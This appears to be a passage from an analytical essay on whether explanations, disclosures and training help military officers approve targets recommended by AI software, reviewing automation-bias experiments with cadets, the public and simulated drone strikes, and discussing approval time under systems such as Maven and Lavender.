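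Some explanations contradicted themselves. In an earlier study of 16 people by the same team, ChatGPT told a participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice. In the larger experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, so the difference may be partly due to those particular questions. Better models may also contradict themselves less often, so people would lose this warning while some answers would still be wrong.

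In the study of 16 people, participants checked sources 30 times and still agreed with a wrong answer four of those times. Sources can also be irrelevant or missing. A model might cite an intercept that has nothing to do with the building, and an officer who saw only that a citation existed would be no better informed.

The current case against relying on written explanations rests heavily on one experiment, which used trivia questions and models from 2024. Its participants had nothing like an officer's training or responsibility. It found that explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. This finding is more credible because it agrees with most of the results from Bansal and colleagues, who used quite different software and tasks. The finding about sources has less support, but it is consistent with the maze studies, because a link to the evidence makes checking easier.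 On this evidence, an army should not count a model's written reasons as a safeguard against wrong targets, but it has some reason to put the source material beside each score.

Secrecy limits what the software can show approvers. If an approver isn't cleared to hear an intercept, the software may be able to give her only a sentence about it. That kind of disclosure made people accept more wrong answers, and she would not get the kind that helped them reject some.

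### Explanation in training and review

An explanation that doesn't help an officer decide in three minutes may still help someone with more time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments after seeing from the model's amounts that it overvalued bathrooms. They say a hidden model would have made this analysis harder. They add that visible rules let policymakers check for forbidden criteria, such as race or a stand-in for it, and that simple rules help people who need to predict what a model will do.

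A reviewer could examine the target formula in the same way. Suppose a candidate scores 10 for value, 10 for urgency and 0 for confidence, because the analysts don't know whether they identified it correctly. Its total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.0, ahead of target A at 6.9. Anyone who knows the weights can find this flaw before the software produces any lists, and a minimum confidence score would fix it.

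An instructor could put the same candidate into an exercise, so that officers learn to check for a low confidence score behind a high total. The apartment experiments didn't test this kind of training, because participants practised only on ordinary apartments and hadn't seen the model fail on anything like the three-bathroom one before they reached it.

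## Whether military approvers can use what is disclosed to them

Officers train for decisions about force and expect to answer for them, so they might use a disclosure better than shoppers or online volunteers do. A few researchers have put military decisions to cadets or members of the public, but none of their experiments varied the order of a list or what participants knew about a ranking logic. The experiments tested how people respond to one piece of advice about one target after learning a little about the adviser, so the results are only indirect evidence about ranked lists.

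### Cadets, the public and an aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to say whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under who had done the same task in a 2022 survey across nine countries.

Participants had to check the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They first practised on five pictures with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the pictures hid some of the features. After most answers an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions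 or that its testing was still under way. They chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, and the estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

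The real gap between cadets and the public may be wider. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so wrong advice can only change a correct answer. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice pictures correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the test were about as accurate, wrong advice led cadets to change roughly 11 percent of their correct answers (8.3/0.77) and the public roughly 35 percent (18.2/0.52).

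But people who are guessing have good reason to take advice from almost anyone, so part of the gap may come from the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft rather than from any training in how to treat a machine. Practice scores made no detectable difference in the researchers' statistical model, though a score from five pictures is a crude measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of rounds compared with 45.1 percent. They treat this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow good automated advice. The cadet figure is hard to interpret because it covers 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519). It therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice confirmed the cadet's answer. The researchers acknowledge that their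 measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

### What cadets did with a label

The cadets used a small disclosure, the description of the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers said the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6 percent when they said testing was under way. The public changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 percent, so the description made almost no difference to them. The paper's tables give overall rates about twice as high as its text, so the contrast between the groups is more trustworthy than the exact rates.

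This is the best available evidence that people with military training act on what they learn about a decision aid. But they learned how far to rely on the adviser, not how a ranking is made or how its order can influence a choice. For target A, the equivalent would be a note that the software behind its score had passed its tests, with no mention of the weights or the target's place at the top of the list.

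The "tested" label also didn't reflect any difference in accuracy, because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random. The cadets could not have known this, and relying more on a tested adviser is sensible. But their response shows that the usefulness of a disclosure depends on its accuracy. If a headquarters described its software as extensively tested, but the testers had never tried it on buildings that had changed hands, officers who pay attention to such descriptions would rely on the software more than people who ignore them.

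The experiment was too small to show whether the label led cadets to accept more wrong advice, since they accepted it only 20 times in the easier rounds with AI. It would also have been too small to test a warning. Researchers would need about 530 rounds with wrong advice in each of two groups to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a warning that halved the cadets' 8.3 percent acceptance rate. The cadets supplied about 260 such rounds altogether.

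### A little knowledge of AI

The 2022 survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI based on familiarity, experience of using it and factual knowledge. People with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middling scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people with a little knowledge of a technology know enough to feel confident about it but not enough to recognise its limits.

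If that is right, a short briefing on how the software ranks targets could make an approver more willing to follow it. She would have moved from the bottom of the curve to its peak, and only long experience would make her less willing again.

The evidence for this is thin. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's AI background and did not assign it, so other differences between those people may explain the curve. They counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate of changes need not mean more over-reliance. The fall at the top depends on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about a third of the maximum. In the later comparison with West Point, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

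### Decisions to kill with a fallible adviser

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked participants to decide whether to fire, which the aircraft task did not, and warned them about their adviser, a robot. The participants were 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online, and each flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. They then heard the robot's opinion, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

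Beforehand, the researchers showed participants images of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would cost civilian lives, so refusing to fire was not a safe choice. The robot was scripted to say that it could be wrong and that the final decisions were the participant's. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds.

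When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and online participants 67.3 percent. Students' accuracy in those rounds was 53.8 percent, compared with 72.1 percent for first answers generally. Online participants' accuracy was 41.3 percent, which is worse than guessing, compared with 65.0 percent for first answers. Accuracy fell because most first answers were right and the robot disagreed without regard to accuracy, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed.

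All participants received the warning, so the study cannot show how much it reduced the robot's influence, but a great deal of influence remained. The warning gave no error rate and did not indicate which opinions were wrong, unlike the labels that helped voters in Epstein's research find pages favouring the other candidate. Participants rated the robot's intelligence at about 4 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it higher deferred to it more often. Apparently they could accept that the robot made mistakes and still believe it was right in a particular case.

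Students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence higher before hearing from it (66 out of 100) than those who changed their answer (49). This fits de Ridder and colleagues' hypothesis that people who are torn are the easiest to sway.

One mildly encouraging result is that participants were less ready to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to persuade people to cause harm than to refrain from it. But an approver would benefit from this only if she had already decided for herself that the people in a building were civilians, and a target list reaches her with those people already identified as enemies.

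Participants in the drone task could not look again at the marked picture, whereas people in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the aircraft with a guide. This may partly explain why the drone participants deferred so much more to their advisers. The experiments also differed in their advisers, stakes and participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and call for studies with soldiers.

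### Feeling responsible and giving reasons

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues studied military cadets who played drone operators. According to the preprint, the cadets decided whether to attack based on the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The AI's behaviour influenced their decisions. They also reported less responsibility when they worked with either of two AIs. An indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens, rose in the morally difficult rounds.

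The two measures moved in different directions, which is another reason not to judge authorship by what approvers say they feel. An officer who feels less responsible for approving A may still have read the file and be able to defend the strike. But if advice from software does make approvers feel less responsible, they might put less effort into checking. A notice that emphasizes how carefully the software assessed each target could make that worse, though the study did not test one.

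*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, gives a more favourable picture. Participants advised by a robot often doubted that a machine could understand right and wrong. None mentioned following the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

These are people's accounts of their own choices, and people can give sincere reasons for a choice that a list has influenced. The participants' doubts were also mostly about the robot's morals. One distrusted its moral reasoning but thought it "probably has some decent informational backing". An officer with the same attitude would refuse to let software decide whether a strike was worth the harm, but might accept its confidence score of 9 without checking the record behind it.

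### Time and volume

US forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the Iran war, or at least one every 86 seconds. This pace doesn't show how long an approver spent on each target, because several people could have been approving at once and staff may have prepared many of the targets long before. Reviewing 1,000 targets for three minutes each would take 50 hours of work, which seven people could finish in a little over seven hours. Public accounts don't give the number of approvers or how much time each had.

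Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly cut the time needed to bring information to senior commanders for decision from hours or days to minutes. They also cite Probasco's finding that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two groups handled the same number of targets, each target now gets about a hundredth of the staff time. Much of the old work was probably fetching and copying data, and losing that does little harm. But staff who have time to question a target are also best placed to use a disclosure about it.

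In March 2026, 120 House Democrats wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what part AI had played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations", according to The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026). Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes further questions from the letter, including whether people review the AI's work "and at what point". The Democrats also asked whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. Military investigators have reportedly made a preliminary finding that US forces made a targeting mistake, but that does not answer these questions.

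The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House, took up the same subject at its hearing on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions" among its concerns. The witnesses included staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Oliverio reports that their doubts about human approval concerned approvers who lack the time, the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation. Telling approvers how an AI ranked targets can give them the information, but not the time or the ability.

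### Lavender and the seconds per target

The best-known claim about approval time concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people by how likely they are to be militants. According to reports in 2024, officers had only seconds to decide on each person it flagged. The Israeli army denied at the time that it used AI to identify militants or predict who was one. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. They say the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted in the rules of engagement.

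If officers really had only seconds to decide, they could not have used an explanation of the score, however good it was. If commanders had already settled what level of doubt was acceptable, officers were applying the commanders' cut-off, and an explanation would have told officers about a decision they had no authority to change. The commanders would have been the people who most needed to understand how often a score above the cut-off was wrong.

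### Training, lawyers and time

Defenders of human approval can object that these experiments leave out most of the safeguards on a real decision. Participants worked alone on an unfamiliar task, while an officer has years of training, a legal adviser, and a staff that checks targets before she sees them. American doctrine has long distinguished deliberate targeting, which staff plan in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets found too late to plan for. In deliberate targeting, an approver may have days to ask why one target ranks above another.

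| | Aircraft task | Drone task | Approving from a ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees or does first | Gives her own answer | Gives her own answer | Sees the recommendation |
| Time | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | No limit for the first answer, but from memory | Minutes to days |
| Chance to check the advice | Good in easier rounds | None | Depends on the target |
| Other people involved | None | None | Analysts, staff officers, a lawyer |

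The cadets' results give this objection some weight. In their 2023 paper, Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public by saying there was no reason to expect people who make such identifications in practice to differ from everyone else. The later comparison found that West Point cadets accepted less than half as much wrong advice as the public. Experiments on civilians may therefore overstate how readily trained approvers accept bad recommendations.

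It is less clear that training explains the cadets' advantage, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it does. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI than the public. On balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. Such scepticism would help an officer reject a wrong target even without disclosure.

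By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which urges states to train "personnel who use or approve the use of military AI capabilities" to understand the systems' limits and avoid relying on them too much. The declaration goes further than the military principles on traceability because it covers the approver's own reactions as well as the machine. It doesn't mention the order of a list or require a notice at the moment of approval. At the hearing, Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston also called for specialised training.

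Trained crews can still trust an automated system too much or wrongly override it. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Both cases involved urgent decisions about aircraft, so they are weak evidence about strikes that staff plan over several days.

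The experiments don't show how much extra time helps, because none gave participants more than a few minutes per target. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. The effect is modest next to the average rate of 23 percent, and the comparison doesn't separate time from visibility. Research on defaults by de Ridder and colleagues suggests that time alone does little. Extra time probably helps most when an officer can spend it on something that would expose a mistake, such as new images of the building.

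Staff review helps to the extent that reviewers are independent. Suppose 10 of 100 listed targets are wrong, and an analyst, a lawyer and the approver would each catch half of the wrong ones. If they judge separately, about one wrong target gets through (10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25). If all three rely on the same outdated record, they miss the same five. A lawyer who asks whether a command post is a lawful target does not find out whether the building is still a command post. Disclosing the date and source of each record to all the reviewers would help.

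One difference in the table gave the laboratory participants an advantage. In both tasks they answered before they received advice, and having to commit first reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's experiment on meals. An approver usually sees a target because somebody has already recommended it. She has no first answer of her own, so the cadets' 8.3 percent may underestimate how often she would accept a wrong target, despite her other advantages. The aircraft task also did not measure errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the software gave no alert. For example, an approver might not ask what stands next to a building because nothing on her screen has marked it.

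Kahn and colleagues propose experiments with teams, mid-career officers and non-commissioned officers. A staff exercise could include features that all the existing studies lack. Half the teams would receive a list with a particular target ranked first, and the other half would receive a list with the same target ranked third. Some teams in each half would also be told which kind of target the ranking favours. The teams would have their usual lawyer and hours, and the exercise staff would know which targets were wrong.

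An army's procedures could undo the advantage of having well-trained approvers. Kahn and colleagues warn that an army might issue standing instructions to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such an instruction could approve a wrong target even if she understood how the list was made. Telling her more about the ranking would not help unless her commander also let her act on what she learned.
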